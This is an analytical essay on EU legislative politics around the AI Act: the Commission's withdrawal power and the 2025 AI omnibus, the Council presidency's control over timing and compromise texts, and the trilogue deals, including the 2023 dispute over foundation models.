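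In *Council v Commission* (Case C-409/13, 2015), the European Court of Justice sided with the Commission, holding that the right to propose a law includes the right to withdraw the proposal, as long as the Council has not yet acted on it. But the court also held that this right is not a veto. The Commission must give its reasons and, if challenged in court, support them with convincing evidence or arguments. It may withdraw a proposal when planned amendments would defeat its purpose, after taking the other institutions' concerns into account. The withdrawal of the emergency aid proposal met that test because the Commission had proposed the law to speed up decisions, and the amendment would have kept the slow procedure.

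Ankersmit (2015), in *Curtailing the Commission's right to withdraw*, pointed out that the judgment opened withdrawals to challenge on procedure and substance. The EU institutions then wrote provisions on withdrawal into their 2016 agreement on lawmaking, and Parliament added some to its own rules. According to *The Commission's power to withdraw legislative proposals and its parliamentarisation*, both sets of provisions aimed to bring withdrawal decisions into the institutions' joint planning, so that Parliament would hear of them earlier.

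The Court's test limits the Commission most when an amendment is unwelcome but harmless to the proposal's main aim. Withdrawing a proposal for a new law leaves no law, while withdrawing a proposal to change an existing law leaves that law as it is, which may be the outcome the Commission wants least.

### What trilogues do to the Commission's text

Parliament, the Council and the Commission usually settle a law in informal talks called trilogues. Some scholars suspected that trilogues would weaken the Commission, because Parliament and the Council could agree on changes directly and would need it less as a mediator. Others expected trilogues to strengthen it, because it takes part from the start and can still withdraw its proposal.

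Laloux, in *The effect of trilogues on the European Commission's success in legislative negotiations*, tested this on 1,192 EU laws adopted between 1999 and 2016. Software counted how many words someone would have to add, delete, replace or move to turn each proposal into the final law. The count, adjusted for length, gives a score from 0 to 1, roughly the chance that any one word changed. The analysis controlled for several factors, including disagreement inside the institutions, the complexity of the proposal and the year.

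Earlier studies had reached conflicting results, which Laloux traced partly to how they sorted the laws. About 19% of the laws in the sample were "trivial agreements", which Parliament and the Council passed without needing to negotiate and which barely changed the Commission's text. If these count as formal procedure, informal negotiation seems to raise the score by 0.12 compared with laws settled formally at second reading. When Laloux put trivial agreements in a separate category, informally negotiated laws scored 0.04 lower than those second-reading laws. The difference between the two groups disappeared when changes were simply counted.

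Laloux offers two explanations. The Commission may defend its text as well in trilogues as it did before, or it may never have been able to defend it, so trilogues did not weaken its position. The data are consistent with both. A word count also doesn't measure how much a change matters. For example, replacing "2026" with "2027" changes one word but postpones a duty by a year. For AI rules, the study is mainly a reason not to blame trilogues for the differences between a proposal and the final law.

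### Why the Commission reopened the AI Act

The Commission published the AI omnibus on 19 November 2025, less than sixteen months after the Act entered into force. The omnibus was one of several packages under a programme, announced in February 2025, to make EU law simpler and cheaper for business. The programme was partly a response to a 2024 report by Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, on Europe's weak competitiveness.

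In its explanatory memorandum, the European Commission gave a more specific reason. Its consultations had found delays in technical standards and national authorities, which Parliament and the Council would later cite, as well as a lack of guidance and delays in naming the bodies that assess products. The Commission argued that these delays would raise costs and slow innovation. It proposed to start the high-risk duties once it had confirmed that standards or other support tools were available, and no later than the dates the omnibus eventually fixed.

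The Commission did not publish a full impact assessment, the study of alternatives that normally accompanies a major proposal. It said the amendments were technical and left no policy options worth comparing. This is hard to accept, since a fixed delay, a conditional delay and no delay were all options, and Parliament and the Council later chose between the first two.

Late standards explain only part of the proposal. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS, reported that the Commission expected savings of up to €429.5 million a year. About €223 million of that would come from replacing companies' duty to make their staff literate in AI with a task for governments and the Commission. That duty already applied and did not depend on the high-risk standards. Changing the high-risk timetable accounted for between €68 million and €204 million. Once the Commission had a reason to reopen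 the Act, it could add changes that would hardly have justified a separate proposal.

The proposal did not change the safety duties on general-purpose models or the list of prohibited practices, both of which already applied. The delay in standards for high-risk systems had little bearing on either, and the makers of general-purpose models also had a code of practice to work with.

Because of this choice, companies that wanted later high-risk dates could start from a text that already contained them. Anyone who wanted looser duties for general-purpose models had to find majorities for an amendment in both Parliament and the Council. Unless the file went to conciliation, they also had to win over either the Commission or every government. A provision left out of a proposal can still be changed, but those who want the change have to do more of the work.

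Opponents of the omnibus seem to have understood this. Shortly before the Commission published it, civil society groups and trade unions called on it to halt any attempt to reopen the Act. Three months later, with the proposal under negotiation, they were asking for the return of one duty, the registration of systems that providers judge not to be high-risk. In *A Digital Omnibus*, a study for Parliament's internal market committee, Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė (2026) advised lawmakers to use guidance and standards where they could and to reopen laws only where necessary.

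### What Parliament and the Council added

On 13 March 2026, the Council added the new ban on "nudifier" tools and AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which the Commission had not proposed. Five days later, Parliament's two lead committees voted 101 to 9, with 8 abstentions, to adopt a report that also banned nudifier tools.

The ban had little to do with simplification, but it did not prevent any of the simplifications in the omnibus. The Commission would therefore have struggled to justify withdrawing the proposal under the Court's 2015 test. So the Commission could decide whether lawmakers would revise the Act in 2026, but it could not limit them to the subjects it had chosen.

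Without the omnibus, Parliament and the Council could only have asked the Commission for a proposal on nudifier tools. They had a majority for the ban but needed an open bill to add it to, and the Commission had already proposed one for other reasons. Lawmakers who want to weaken a rule can also use an open bill, so even a narrow and sensible correction to an AI law puts the rest of it at some risk.

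### The AI Liability Directive

The Commission used its gatekeeping power more plainly on liability for harm caused by AI systems. In 2020 Parliament asked for EU rules making operators of high-risk systems strictly liable, meaning liable even without fault. In September 2022 the Commission proposed the milder AI Liability Directive. In certain cases, courts would have presumed that a company's fault had caused the harm unless the company showed otherwise. They could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems.

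Lawmakers suspended work on the AI liability directive until they had adopted the AI Act, and resumed it after the Commission updated the text in July 2024, according to the European Parliament's tracking page, *AI liability directive*. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal, giving the reason as "No foreseeable agreement" (IAPP, *European Commission withdraws AI liability directive from consideration*). Commissioners approved the withdrawal in July, and the notice appeared in October, according to the Council of the EU's *Withdrawal of Commission proposals* (2025).

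The announcement came only about seven months after work had resumed, which is early to give up on an agreement. Parliament's legal affairs committee was planning a vote for January 2026, and Poland, which then chaired the Council, wanted to continue. Kroet (2025) reported in *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals* that some lawmakers and governments had resisted the withdrawal. But in May 2025 Parliament's internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary and recommended rejecting it. The announcement followed a summit in Paris at which the US vice president, JD Vance, criticised Europe's approach to AI regulation. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) says American opposition may have played a part, but that the directive's prospects were already poor.

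The withdrawal removed the chance of a majority forming later, for instance after a serious accident. If no majority would ever have formed, it changed little, since an unadopted proposal has no legal effect. Parliament did not contest the withdrawal. Its legal affairs committee rejected a proposal for a court challenge on 3 December 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

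Parliament did sue over a proposal on patents that the Commission had withdrawn in the same decision. According to the case notice, *European Parliament v European Commission* (European Court of Justice, 2026), Parliament argues that the Commission exceeded its powers and upset the balance between the institutions. The Commission said it withdrew the patent proposal because Parliament and the Council would not agree on it, whereas in the dispute over emergency aid it acted because they were about to agree.

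### Does the Commission only follow governments and industry?

The Commission may matter less than this account implies if it simply proposes what governments and companies ask for. The omnibus's history gives this objection some support. On 23 October 2025, less than a month before the proposal, the heads of state and government called on the Commission to propose more simplification packages, including on digital rules. The Commission had already asked governments for their views in Council working groups in June and September. It also revised the high-risk timetable, which EPRS reports several business groups had requested, while NGOs and citizens disputed the need for a change.

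Older evidence supports this. Häge and Toshkov note in *Anticipating Resistance* that only about one in twenty Commission proposals fails, which could mean that the Commission is powerful or that it proposes only what it expects governments to accept. Their model resembles the one above, except that the Commission wants more European integration and makes no proposal if the Council would block it or turn it into something worse, in its view, than the existing policy. They compared the number of directives proposed between 1976 and 2003 with governments' attitudes to the EU. As the model predicts, the Commission proposed more when governments favoured integration.

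Their study counts the Commission's proposals but doesn't measure their content, and the content of the omnibus fits the objection less well. The Commission wanted to decide for itself when standards were ready and the high-risk duties could start, but the Council and Parliament's committees preferred fixed dates. It wanted to scrap registration for systems that providers judge not to be high-risk, and both restored a simpler version. It also proposed that its own AI Office supervise many more systems, which it estimated would need 53 staff, while the Council wanted national authorities to keep some of that work. The proposal would not have needed so many changes if the Commission had merely written down what governments wanted. Still, the Council kept most of it, and nobody with a vote seems to have fought hard for the original high-risk dates.

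The objection is therefore stronger on whether the Act would be reopened than on what the proposal would contain. Governments and much of industry were pressing for simpler rules, which were also part of the Commission's own programme, so some revision of the high-risk duties was likely. The Commission's choices mattered more for the literacy duty, which it included in the proposal, and for the duties on general-purpose models, which it left out. Its control over proposals protects an AI rule only while it does not want to reopen that rule. The Commission drafted the AI Act in 2021 and proposed loosening it four years later.

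## The Council presidency: control of timing and compromise texts

The government holding the Council presidency decides when the Council will discuss a Commission proposal to change an EU law. The presidency rotates among the 27 member states every six months. Denmark held it when the Commission proposed the AI omnibus in November 2025, and Cyprus took over on 1 January 2026. The Commission chose to reopen the AI Act but could not control how fast the governments would work or which draft they would negotiate on.

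The EU treaties contain very little about the Council presidency's role. Häge (2019), in *The Presidency of the Council of the European Union*, traces most of it to the Council's internal rules and to habits governments have built up over decades. Except in foreign affairs, the presidency chairs meetings at every level, from ministers down to the working parties of national officials who examine proposals in detail. It draws up the agendas, writes the compromise texts, talks privately with each government to find out what it would accept, and negotiates for the Council in trilogues.

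### Scheduling power and proposal power

The political scientist Jonas Tallberg distinguishes three ways a presidency can shape the Council's agenda. It can put a new issue on the agenda, as Finland did in 1999 with a policy for the EU's northern neighbours. It can structure the agenda by giving some issues more meetings than others. It can keep an issue off the agenda by ignoring it or by offering a text that the other governments are bound to reject. Vaznonytė (2022), in *Entrepreneurs of Compromise*, argues that presidencies have lost most of their power to add issues since the Treaty of Lisbon took effect in 2009. A permanent president now chairs the summits of national leaders, and groups of three successive presidencies have to agree on an 18-month programme. Presidencies can still structure the agenda and keep issues off it.

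Häge (2017), in *The scheduling power of the EU Council Presidency*, distinguishes a presidency's scheduling power, which it uses to allocate meetings, from its proposal power, which it uses to draft compromises. Other governments treat the two very differently. In its handbook for presidencies, the Council accepts that the choice and order of files will partly reflect the presidency's own political priorities, but it requires the presidency to be neutral in negotiations. A government that wrote its own wishes into a compromise text would therefore break the norm.

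The other governments have good reason to worry less about scheduling than about biased texts. Any government, or the Commission, can ask for a meeting or an agenda item. They rarely gain much by insisting, because a presidency can hold up a file for six months at most, and a quarrel would disrupt a timetable that depends on scarce rooms and interpreters. A biased text could disadvantage them for as long as the law lasts.

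### Evidence on timing

To measure scheduling power, Häge obtained the Council's records of almost 79,000 meeting entries from 1995 to 2014 and selected the working party meetings. Häge calculated the monthly share of meeting time that went to each of 17 policy areas, removed long-term trends, and divided the remaining variation into differences between presidencies, seasonal patterns and everything else.

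Differences between presidencies accounted for about 37% of the variation in research, 29% in telecommunications, 28% in fisheries, 10% in transport and none in environment. Häge suggests that environment is different because a single working party handles nearly all internal environmental files and meets every week, so a presidency can add or remove little meeting time.

These figures are consistent with the idea of scheduling power but don't prove it, because a crisis that happened to last six months would look the same in the data as a presidency's priorities. Häge also measured whole policy areas, so the results wouldn't show whether a presidency had neglected one file and given the time to another in the same area.

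In *The rotating Presidency of the Council of the EU*, Vaznonytė (2020) hand-coded presidency programmes from 1997 to 2017 and found that the importance a government attached to an issue best explained the issue's prominence in its programme. But presidencies inherit most of their work. Since the Treaty of Lisbon, the emphasis on different issues has changed by only about 30% on average from one presidency to the next.

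Two case studies show how a government can use the presidency to delay a law it opposes. In 1992 the British government opposed a directive on working time and stalled the negotiations while it held the presidency, but the directive passed the following year. In 1999 Germany inherited an informal agreement on a directive about scrapped cars. It put off the formal adoption until the end of its term and used the time to look for governments that would help it block the agreement. Germany's delay was also a way to change the directive's content. Häge cautions that both directives were unusually controversial and that large countries may behave differently from small ones.

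Workplace safety rules are a closer parallel to AI rules. Andreas Warntjen followed a group of disputed proposals on occupational health and safety through twelve presidencies. While holding the presidency, countries with low safety standards scheduled fewer meetings on these proposals and made less effort to advance them than countries with high standards.

The 18-month programmes were meant to reduce these swings, and they may have sped up the Council's work. *The Trio Presidency and the Efficiency of Council Decision-Making* (van Gruisen, 2019) compared 1,927 proposals from before and after the system began in January 2007. At any given time, a pending proposal was 51% more likely to reach a first agreement in the Council under the new system. A simpler comparison of monthly averages also showed an improvement, but it was only marginally significant. *Voting Behavior in the Council of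 the European Union* (van Gruisen, Vangerven and Crombez, 2017) analysed votes on 1,038 acts and found that the three governments in a group vote for laws more often than they otherwise would. Holding the presidency itself made no further difference to their votes.

These studies suggest that three governments share some control over the agenda. Vaznonytė is more sceptical, because the joint programmes are broad and tend to be out of date by the end of the term. The AI omnibus is an example, since Poland, Denmark and Cyprus began their joint term in January 2025, a month before the Commission announced its simplification programme.

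### Evidence on content

The best-known estimate of how much a presidency influences the content of laws comes from Warntjen's *The Council Presidency* (2008), which uses expert interviews on 66 controversial proposals pending in 1999 and 2000. For each disputed issue, the experts placed the governments' positions, the status quo and the final outcome on a scale from 0 to 100. Warntjen used 94 issues, which gave 1,381 observations, each of one government's position on one issue.

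Warntjen then compared actual outcomes with two predictions of what would have happened if the presidency had no special influence. One came from the pivot model, in which governments bargain hard. The other was an average of all positions, weighted by each government's voting power and how much it cared. A government counted as successful if the actual outcome was closer to its position than the prediction was. The table gives the estimated chance of success, with other factors held at their average.

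| Prediction used | Commission on the government's side? | Without the presidency | Holding the presidency when the law was signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard bargaining | No | 14.5% | 30.8% |
| Hard bargaining | Yes | 32.4% | 55.7% |
| Weighted average | No | 28.2% | 43.7% |
| Weighted average | Yes | 49.9% | 66.3% |

In the first row, holding the presidency adds 16.3 percentage points, nearly as much as the Commission's support does. Holding it at earlier stages had no consistent effect.

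Thomson (2008), in *The Council Presidency in the European Union*, also found that outcomes were more favourable to the government that held the presidency when a law was adopted. This is weaker confirmation because both studies used the same set of proposals. Thomson measured how far each outcome was from a government's position, which Warntjen criticised because the scale means different things on different issues. On one education programme, 100 points could stand for €2.5 billion of funding or a change of wording, depending on the issue. The similar results from two methods are still somewhat reassuring.

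A more serious problem is that presidencies influence when the Council adopts a law. Suppose six laws are ready for adoption, and the government in the chair likes three of them. Even with no influence over their content, it can finish those three and leave the others to its successor. A researcher looking at the laws adopted in those six months would find that the presidency got its way every time. In a 2019 review, Häge makes this criticism of all the studies that use these data, and Warntjen had already acknowledged that presidencies might influence the timing of decisions rather than their content.

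The date of signing is also a rough guide to which country was in charge. Belgium held the presidency when the original AI Act was signed, although negotiators had struck the deal under Spain.

Deniz Aksoy found that countries received a larger share of EU funds when they held the presidency during budget negotiations. This advantage is harder to explain by control of timing, because the EU needs a budget every year. Häge calls it a puzzle that the other governments allow the advantage.

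Most case studies find less influence on content, and several attribute this to the norm of neutrality. In the 1990s a German presidency met fierce resistance when it tried at the last minute to bring a pollution directive closer to German standards, although parts of its text survived. In 2007 Germany gave up its own fairly accommodating line on Russia to build a common EU position. Mareike Kleine instead argues that a presidency can mediate only if other member states believe it has nothing to gain, so it shelves the files on which it wants something unusual. If Kleine is right, those files are missing from the statistics, which therefore overstate presidencies' influence.

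The presidency's influence on outcomes may also have waned after ten countries joined the EU in 2004, as Javier Arregui and Thomson suggest. Nearly all the evidence for a strong effect comes from when the Council had 15 governments. Scheduling power seems to have held up better, since officials whom Warntjen interviewed after the Treaty of Lisbon still thought that presidencies shaped the agenda.

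### How Denmark and Cyprus handled the AI omnibus

Denmark had six weeks left in its presidency when the Commission published the omnibus. Two days later, the Commission gave a presentation to the Council group in charge of simplification, according to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025). Denmark then prepared a discussion paper for a meeting on 15 December. The paper, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (part on AI)* (2025), called for the fastest possible work on the dates for the high-risk duties, which would otherwise start in August 2026. It also noted that some national parliaments were probably still examining the proposal.

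The paper asked governments whether they agreed with a delay, how long it should be, and whether it should depend on the Commission's judgement that standards were ready. Denmark had already announced that it intended to move quickly on the extension. It steered the discussion about as far as a presidency can without taking a side on the details.

Cyprus circulated a note on the omnibus on 18 December, before it took over the presidency (Council of the EU, *Note by the incoming Cyprus Presidency on the proposal on Omnibus VII*, 2025). The omnibus was the only legislative file at the first meeting of the simplification group that Cyprus chaired, on 9 January. Cyprus wanted the governments to agree on a negotiating position by March or April (Agence Europe, *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council launches technical work on simplifying AI Act*), and they did so on 13 March. It wanted a deal with Parliament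 in May (Inside Privacy, *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed Digital Omnibus on AI*) and got one in the first half of that month. The Council adopted the law on 29 June, the day before the Cypriot presidency ended. The whole omnibus took about seven months, whereas van Gruisen estimated in 2019 that a first agreement in the Council alone took about 15 months on average.

Cyprus's first compromise text already contained much of what the Council later defended, including the fixed dates for the high-risk duties and the return of the registration duty. It also restored the rule that companies may use sensitive personal data to look for bias only where strictly necessary, and it removed AI in critical infrastructure from the AI Office's authority. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2026) explains the text article by article.

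Cyprus seems to have based these changes on existing ideas. It drafted the text from the governments' feedback, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council puts brakes on Commission’s ambitions to simplify AI Act*. Denmark's paper had already included fixed dates as an option. The governments then responded to Cyprus's text with 226 pages of comments and amendments, according to Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to omnibus on AI*.

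The biggest addition came from Spain, which did not hold the presidency. It proposed a ban on sexual deepfakes, and the comments of 21 governments that the Council of the EU compiled in early March show that the proposal put the timetable at risk. Belgium supported the aim but did not want it to slow the omnibus down. Finland opposed any addition that would push adoption closer to August. Ireland supported the ban. Denmark, which no longer held the presidency, praised the pace and wanted the omnibus to concentrate on the dates. Cyprus, which now held the presidency, had to decide whether there was time for the ban. It included the ban, and the ambassadors endorsed the text while an exception for police work was still to be added, according to MLex's *Common position on AI Act changes endorsed by EU countries* (2026).

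The Cypriot presidency's second draft kept the Commission's plan to take the literacy duty off companies, but the final law did not. It is impossible to tell whether this or any other result was good for Cyprus, because Cyprus was not among the 21 governments that sent comments and its own wishes are not on record.

The omnibus therefore fits the research, which suggests that the presidency has more power over when the Council changes a rule than over the new rule's final content. Even the evidence on timing has a weakness, because almost everyone involved had a reason to hurry. EACCNY (2026), a transatlantic chamber of commerce, reported that a second law the Commission proposed on the same day, on data protection and other digital rules, was still open when the AI part was settled. Cyprus clearly gave the AI part priority, but the data part had no August deadline, so a different presidency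 might well have made the same choice.

### If the presidency had opposed the omnibus

If the government holding the Council presidency from January to June 2026 had wanted the high-risk duties to start on time, it could have called few meetings on the omnibus and put other simplification proposals first. There were many of these, and a June note by the Council of the EU (2026) covers 21 legislative files. The presidency could also have written a compromise text that most governments would reject, or postponed the talks with Parliament.

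Ireland would then have taken over on 1 July, with a month left before the duties began. The governments actually took almost four months to reach a negotiating position and another three and a half to reach adoption. Six months of inactivity would probably have let the original dates take effect.

The other governments would not have had to accept this. Normally it isn't worth fighting a presidency over a six-month delay, but this one would have decided the matter. They could have demanded meetings, and a majority of them can require the president to call a vote. They would have found it harder to replace the chair's daily work of drafting and negotiating. But if Parliament had adopted a text that a qualified majority of governments could accept, the Council could have approved it in a single vote.

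A hostile presidency could have used the time to build a blocking minority, as Germany did in 1999, but it would probably not have found enough allies because there was so much support for later dates.

The same government would have had much less influence in another half-year. In Denmark's place, it could have held up the omnibus for only six weeks. In Ireland's place, it would have taken over after the law had been adopted. A presidency that wanted to save a proposal would have been in an even weaker position, as Poland was when the Commission withdrew the AI Liability Directive.

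Blocking the omnibus would also have blocked the new ban on sexual deepfakes, so a presidency that cared about AI safety might have hesitated.

The order of presidencies is fixed until 2030, so governments and companies can see years ahead which country will hold the presidency when a deadline falls. Greece will hold it on 2 December 2027, when the first postponed high-risk duties are due to start. Lithuania, Greece or both would have to handle any attempt in 2027 to postpone those duties again.

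## Trilogues: how package deals are closed and reopened

Once the governments have a common position, the Council presidency takes it into trilogues with Parliament. The negotiators settle the law as a package, and each side accepts articles it dislikes in return for others it wants. The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models came out of such a deal in December 2023, although the EU's three largest countries had tried to keep binding rules for those models out of the law.

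In the weeks after negotiators announce a deal, governments or members of Parliament can still refuse to adopt it. Lawmakers can also adopt it and rewrite it a few years later. The AI Act deal got through the first weeks almost unchanged, and the omnibus followed two years later.

### From mandate to final vote

Each side needs a mandate before it can negotiate. In Parliament, the committee in charge adopts a report and decides, by a majority of its members, to open talks. Talks can then begin unless a tenth of all members, or political groups of that size, ask for a vote of the full Parliament. Del Monte counts 187 committee mandates between 2019 and 2024. Members challenged 20 of them and lost every time. In the Council, Coreper, the committee of member states' ambassadors, approves most mandates. *Investigation of informal trilogue negotiations since the Lisbon Treaty* (Dionigi and Koop,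 2017) found that the Council ran its side of trilogues by settled practice, without written rules.

Parliament's rapporteur, who drafted the report, leads the talks. Parliament's team also includes the committee chair or a vice-chair and a "shadow" rapporteur from each other political group that wants to take part. If the Council presidency needs to offer more than its mandate allows, it goes back to the ambassadors. Cyprus did this in April 2026 with a five-part compromise on AI in regulated products, set out in the Council of the EU's *Revised mandate for negotiations* (2026).

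Trilogue negotiators work from a four-column table that shows, for each passage of a law, the Commission's proposal, Parliament's position, the Council's position and the compromise wording as it develops. One passage of the AI Act concerned police use of AI to identify people in stored video. Parliament wanted police to get a judge's permission first, while the Council wanted only to class these systems as high-risk and make users notify the authorities. According to Henning's *The Member States' Wish List*, the negotiators agreed to allow such searches for people convicted or suspected of serious crimes.

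Officials and political advisers go through the table in technical meetings, and politicians take up what is left. Between 2015 and 2020, a researcher held 63 anonymous interviews about these negotiations, mostly with people in Parliament, the Commission, the Council and national governments. The interviewees said that technical meetings settled most points and that some political meetings did little more than confirm them. They found it hard to say which points were technical, because even a dull one could become political as soon as somebody objected. Del Monte counts 973 political-level meetings between 2019 and 2024. Of the 415 laws concluded in those years, 118 needed none, and the other 297 averaged a little over three each.

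Negotiators follow the rule that nothing is agreed until everything is agreed, so either side can go back on an article it has provisionally accepted. This lets them trade across chapters, because a side that gives way early can withdraw its concession if the other offers nothing later.

Suppose a law has one chapter on AI models and another on police use of AI. Winning the models chapter is worth 6 points to Parliament and 3 to the Council, while winning the police chapter is worth 4 to Parliament and 7 to the Council. If they meet halfway on each chapter, each gets 5 points. If Parliament takes the models chapter and the Council takes the police chapter, Parliament gets 6 and the Council gets 7. Both prefer the trade, even though each loses a whole chapter.

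After the negotiators reach a provisional agreement, Coreper examines it for the governments, and Parliament's committee takes a single vote on the whole text. Members can still propose amendments when the full Parliament votes, but if one passed, Parliament would have to negotiate with the Council again. Most members therefore face a choice close to the yes-or-no vote in Romer and Rosenthal's school budget model.

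### Deals that fail before adoption

An ambassador who had spent three years on Coreper told an interviewer that governments had reopened only one trilogue deal in that time, on car emissions, after Germany objected late and Chancellor Angela Merkel intervened. A parliamentary assistant who had followed more than thirty trilogues could not remember a concluded deal falling through. These are insiders' recollections, but they are credible because negotiators usually have strong mandates, and if Parliament went back on its word, it would find the Council harder to deal with next time.

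Several deals have failed since those interviews. Euronews' *EU deal on platform workers falls apart, pushing law into limbo* reports that governments blocked a law on platform work in December 2023, about a week after negotiators had agreed on it. Marchal's *Member States reject provisional agreement on corporate due diligence* reports that on 28 February 2024 the Belgian presidency failed to find a qualified majority for a directive that would make large companies check for harm in their supply chains. According to Eunews, Germany had also blocked a law on car emissions after a trilogue deal.

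All these deals failed in the Council. German coalition governments abstain when their parties cannot agree. Because abstentions count against a law, a junior party can deprive a deal of the support of the EU's largest country. That happened with the supply-chain directive. A Green state secretary said the Greens would have voted for it, but the liberal FDP objected and the government had to abstain.

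France then also proposed raising the directive's threshold from 500 employees to 5,000, which would have exempted about 80% of the companies covered, according to *Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive* by the Dutch insurers' association, Verbond van Verzekeraars. Lawmakers adopted a revised directive later in 2024 with a threshold below 5,000. But in December 2025, less than two years after the other governments had declined France's figure, Parliament approved an amendment that set the threshold at 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in revenue, as the German auditors' chamber, WPK, reports in *Trilogue Negotiations on CSRD and CSDDD concluded*.

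Adoption may therefore only postpone a dispute. A government that accepts a text because it lacks the votes to block it may still want to change it once it has more allies.

### Who gets more out of a trilogue

Having little freedom sometimes helps negotiators. If nearly all members of Parliament want the same thing, its negotiators can tell the Council that no other wording would pass. If members are deeply divided, the negotiators can say that any change would break a compromise that was hard to reach.

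Haag (2022) tested this idea on 111 laws that negotiators settled in trilogues between late 2012 and early 2017. Haag counted the word changes needed to turn each side's mandate into the final law and used party manifestos to estimate how divided each side was. The final law was closer to Parliament's mandate when Parliament was united or sharply divided than when it was in between. Haag found no such pattern for the Council, and suggests that the Council's negotiators may not plead internal division because governments' reputation for reaching consensus would make the claim less credible. Like Laloux, Haag uses changed words to measure changed content.

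Earlier studies mostly covered the formal stages of lawmaking. Koenig, Lindberg and colleagues (2007) found that Parliament won most conflicts in conciliation between 1999 and 2002, but that the Council did better when a conflict had several dimensions. Häge (2007) compared two transport cases and found that Parliament had more influence in informal talks than in conciliation, which fits the idea that the Council lacked the staff to handle so many negotiations. Mahr and Ringe (2016), in *Explaining the European Parliament's Legislative Clout*, studied 16,939 amendments to 350 laws between 1999 and 2009. The Council accepted a smaller share of amendments when Parliament's negotiators were ideologically further from the Council. They left out informal early agreements, so their result may not hold for trilogues.

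Party groups also bargain over Parliament's position. For *The predictors of party group bargaining success in the European Parliament* (2026), Bicchi used interviews to establish what each group wanted on 31 proposals from 2019 to 2024, and compared this with the mandate Parliament adopted. The mandates were closer to the middle of the "grand coalition" of large centrist groups than to the middle of the whole Parliament. Groups that supplied the rapporteur got more of what they wanted. Groups with views close to the Council's got less, perhaps because Parliament wanted to start the trilogue further from the Council's position. Unexpectedly, more united groups also did worse. This does not contradict Haag, who studied the unity of Parliament as a whole.

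The grand coalition finding matters most for durability. If a few large groups write the mandate, the law depends on those groups continuing to work together, and a different majority can write the mandate when the law comes up for amendment.

### The dispute over foundation models

The hardest fight over the AI Act concerned general-purpose models, which negotiators then called foundation models. Agence Europe's *AI Act, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models* reports that in autumn 2023 the Spanish presidency proposed stricter rules for "high-impact" models, and that several governments, including France and Germany, objected.

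Opposition hardened in the second week of November, and some governments rejected any rules for these models. Parliament's negotiators reportedly ended a meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk*. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member of Parliament, said in IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure* that the law's chances had looked to be 10% at most that day.

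Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* describes a joint paper of 18 November in which France, Germany and Italy argued that the risk came from how people used AI systems. They wanted developers of foundation models to follow a code of conduct and publish technical information, with penalties only after repeated breaches. The French start-up Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha had warned that heavy regulation would hold them back. Parliament, however, was united in wanting binding rules. Bertuzzi (2024) reports that its members thought it unacceptable to exempt the most powerful models and leave the burden on smaller companies.

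A compromise draft in late November replaced "foundation models" with "general-purpose AI models", required technical documentation of the kind the three governments had proposed, and added codes of practice (Technology's Legal Edge, *EU AI Act update*, 2023).

The final trilogue began on the afternoon of 6 December and took about 37 hours of talks over three days. Agence Europe reports that the negotiators settled the rules on models in the first 22 hours, and that Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed. Developers of general-purpose models would have binding transparency duties. Those whose models posed systemic risks, initially defined as models trained with more than 10^25 calculations, would also have to test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. Codes of practice remained in the law, but as a way to help developers comply.

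### What the two sides traded

The negotiators came back on 8 December to discuss prohibited practices, policing and national security. Here the Council seemed to have the upper hand.

| Subject | Parliament's position | Position of the Council or leading governments | December deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | Binding rules | Code of conduct, with no penalties at first (France, Germany and Italy) | Binding rules, with codes of practice to help companies comply |
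| Live facial recognition by police | Ban | Allowed for listed purposes | Allowed for listed purposes, with prior authorisation |
| Emotion recognition | Near-complete ban | Ban only at work and in education | Ban only at work and in education |
| Sorting people by sensitive traits from biometric data | Ban, unless the person consents | Allowed if linked to a specific crime or threat | Mostly Parliament's position, according to first reports |
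| Military and defence uses | Strict limits on the riskiest uses | Full exemption | Full exemption |

CEPA's *Landmark AI Deal* presents the outcome as a compromise between Parliament and the governments. The order of the talks is consistent with a trade across chapters, since the rules on models were provisional until the rest was agreed. A government that disliked the model rules could have withdrawn its agreement to them on Friday if it had also lost on policing.

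But each side may also have won the chapter on which it was more united, without trading one for the other. On models, Parliament was united and the governments were split. On policing, the governments were united and Parliament was split. Henning published a Council text headed "Prohibitions – final deal", which demanded wide exceptions for the police. The leader of the Social Democrats and Dragoș Tudorache, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, reportedly supported it for a time, while Brando Benifei, the other lead negotiator and also a Social Democrat, opposed it. Parliament's team eventually answered with a list of counter-demands.

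The compromise within the models chapter is easier to trace. The three governments accepted binding duties and got a formal role for codes and a tiered system that puts the heavier duties only on the most capable models. France and Germany fought the chapter again in January, and they would have had less reason to do so if the three governments had traded away their objection for wins on policing.

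### The vote under Belgium

Belgium took over the presidency on 1 January 2024 and sent governments the final text on 24 January. Mangin, in *EU Member States voice their concerns and questions*, reports that Paris and Berlin wanted to revisit general-purpose AI. The French economy ministry asked for new talks with Parliament, but Belgium said there was no time, according to PYMNTS's *EU Member Countries Unanimously Approve Groundbreaking Artificial Intelligence Act Amid Controversy*. The negotiators had already closed the law's articles to changes. Belgium asked governments to accept or reject the text as it stood, and kept the timetable short, partly to limit lobbying.

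France looked for enough allies to win concessions or reject the deal. France, Germany and Italy have about 47% of the EU's population, so with any fourth country they could have blocked it. Austria also had objections, mainly on data protection. But Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing of the FDP, was isolated within the coalition and dropped his objection on 30 January. That left France, Italy and Austria with about 30% of the population, below the 35% they needed. Italy held the G7 presidency, with AI high on the agenda, and wanted to avoid a quarrel. The French government was divided too, because the culture ministry wanted protection for rights holders and the interior ministry liked the exceptions for police.

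On 2 February 2024 all 27 ambassadors approved the AI Act text. Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement* reports that France had obtained regular updates to the systemic risk threshold and a mention of trade secrets in the preamble. Some of the governments' remaining wishes went into an accompanying declaration.

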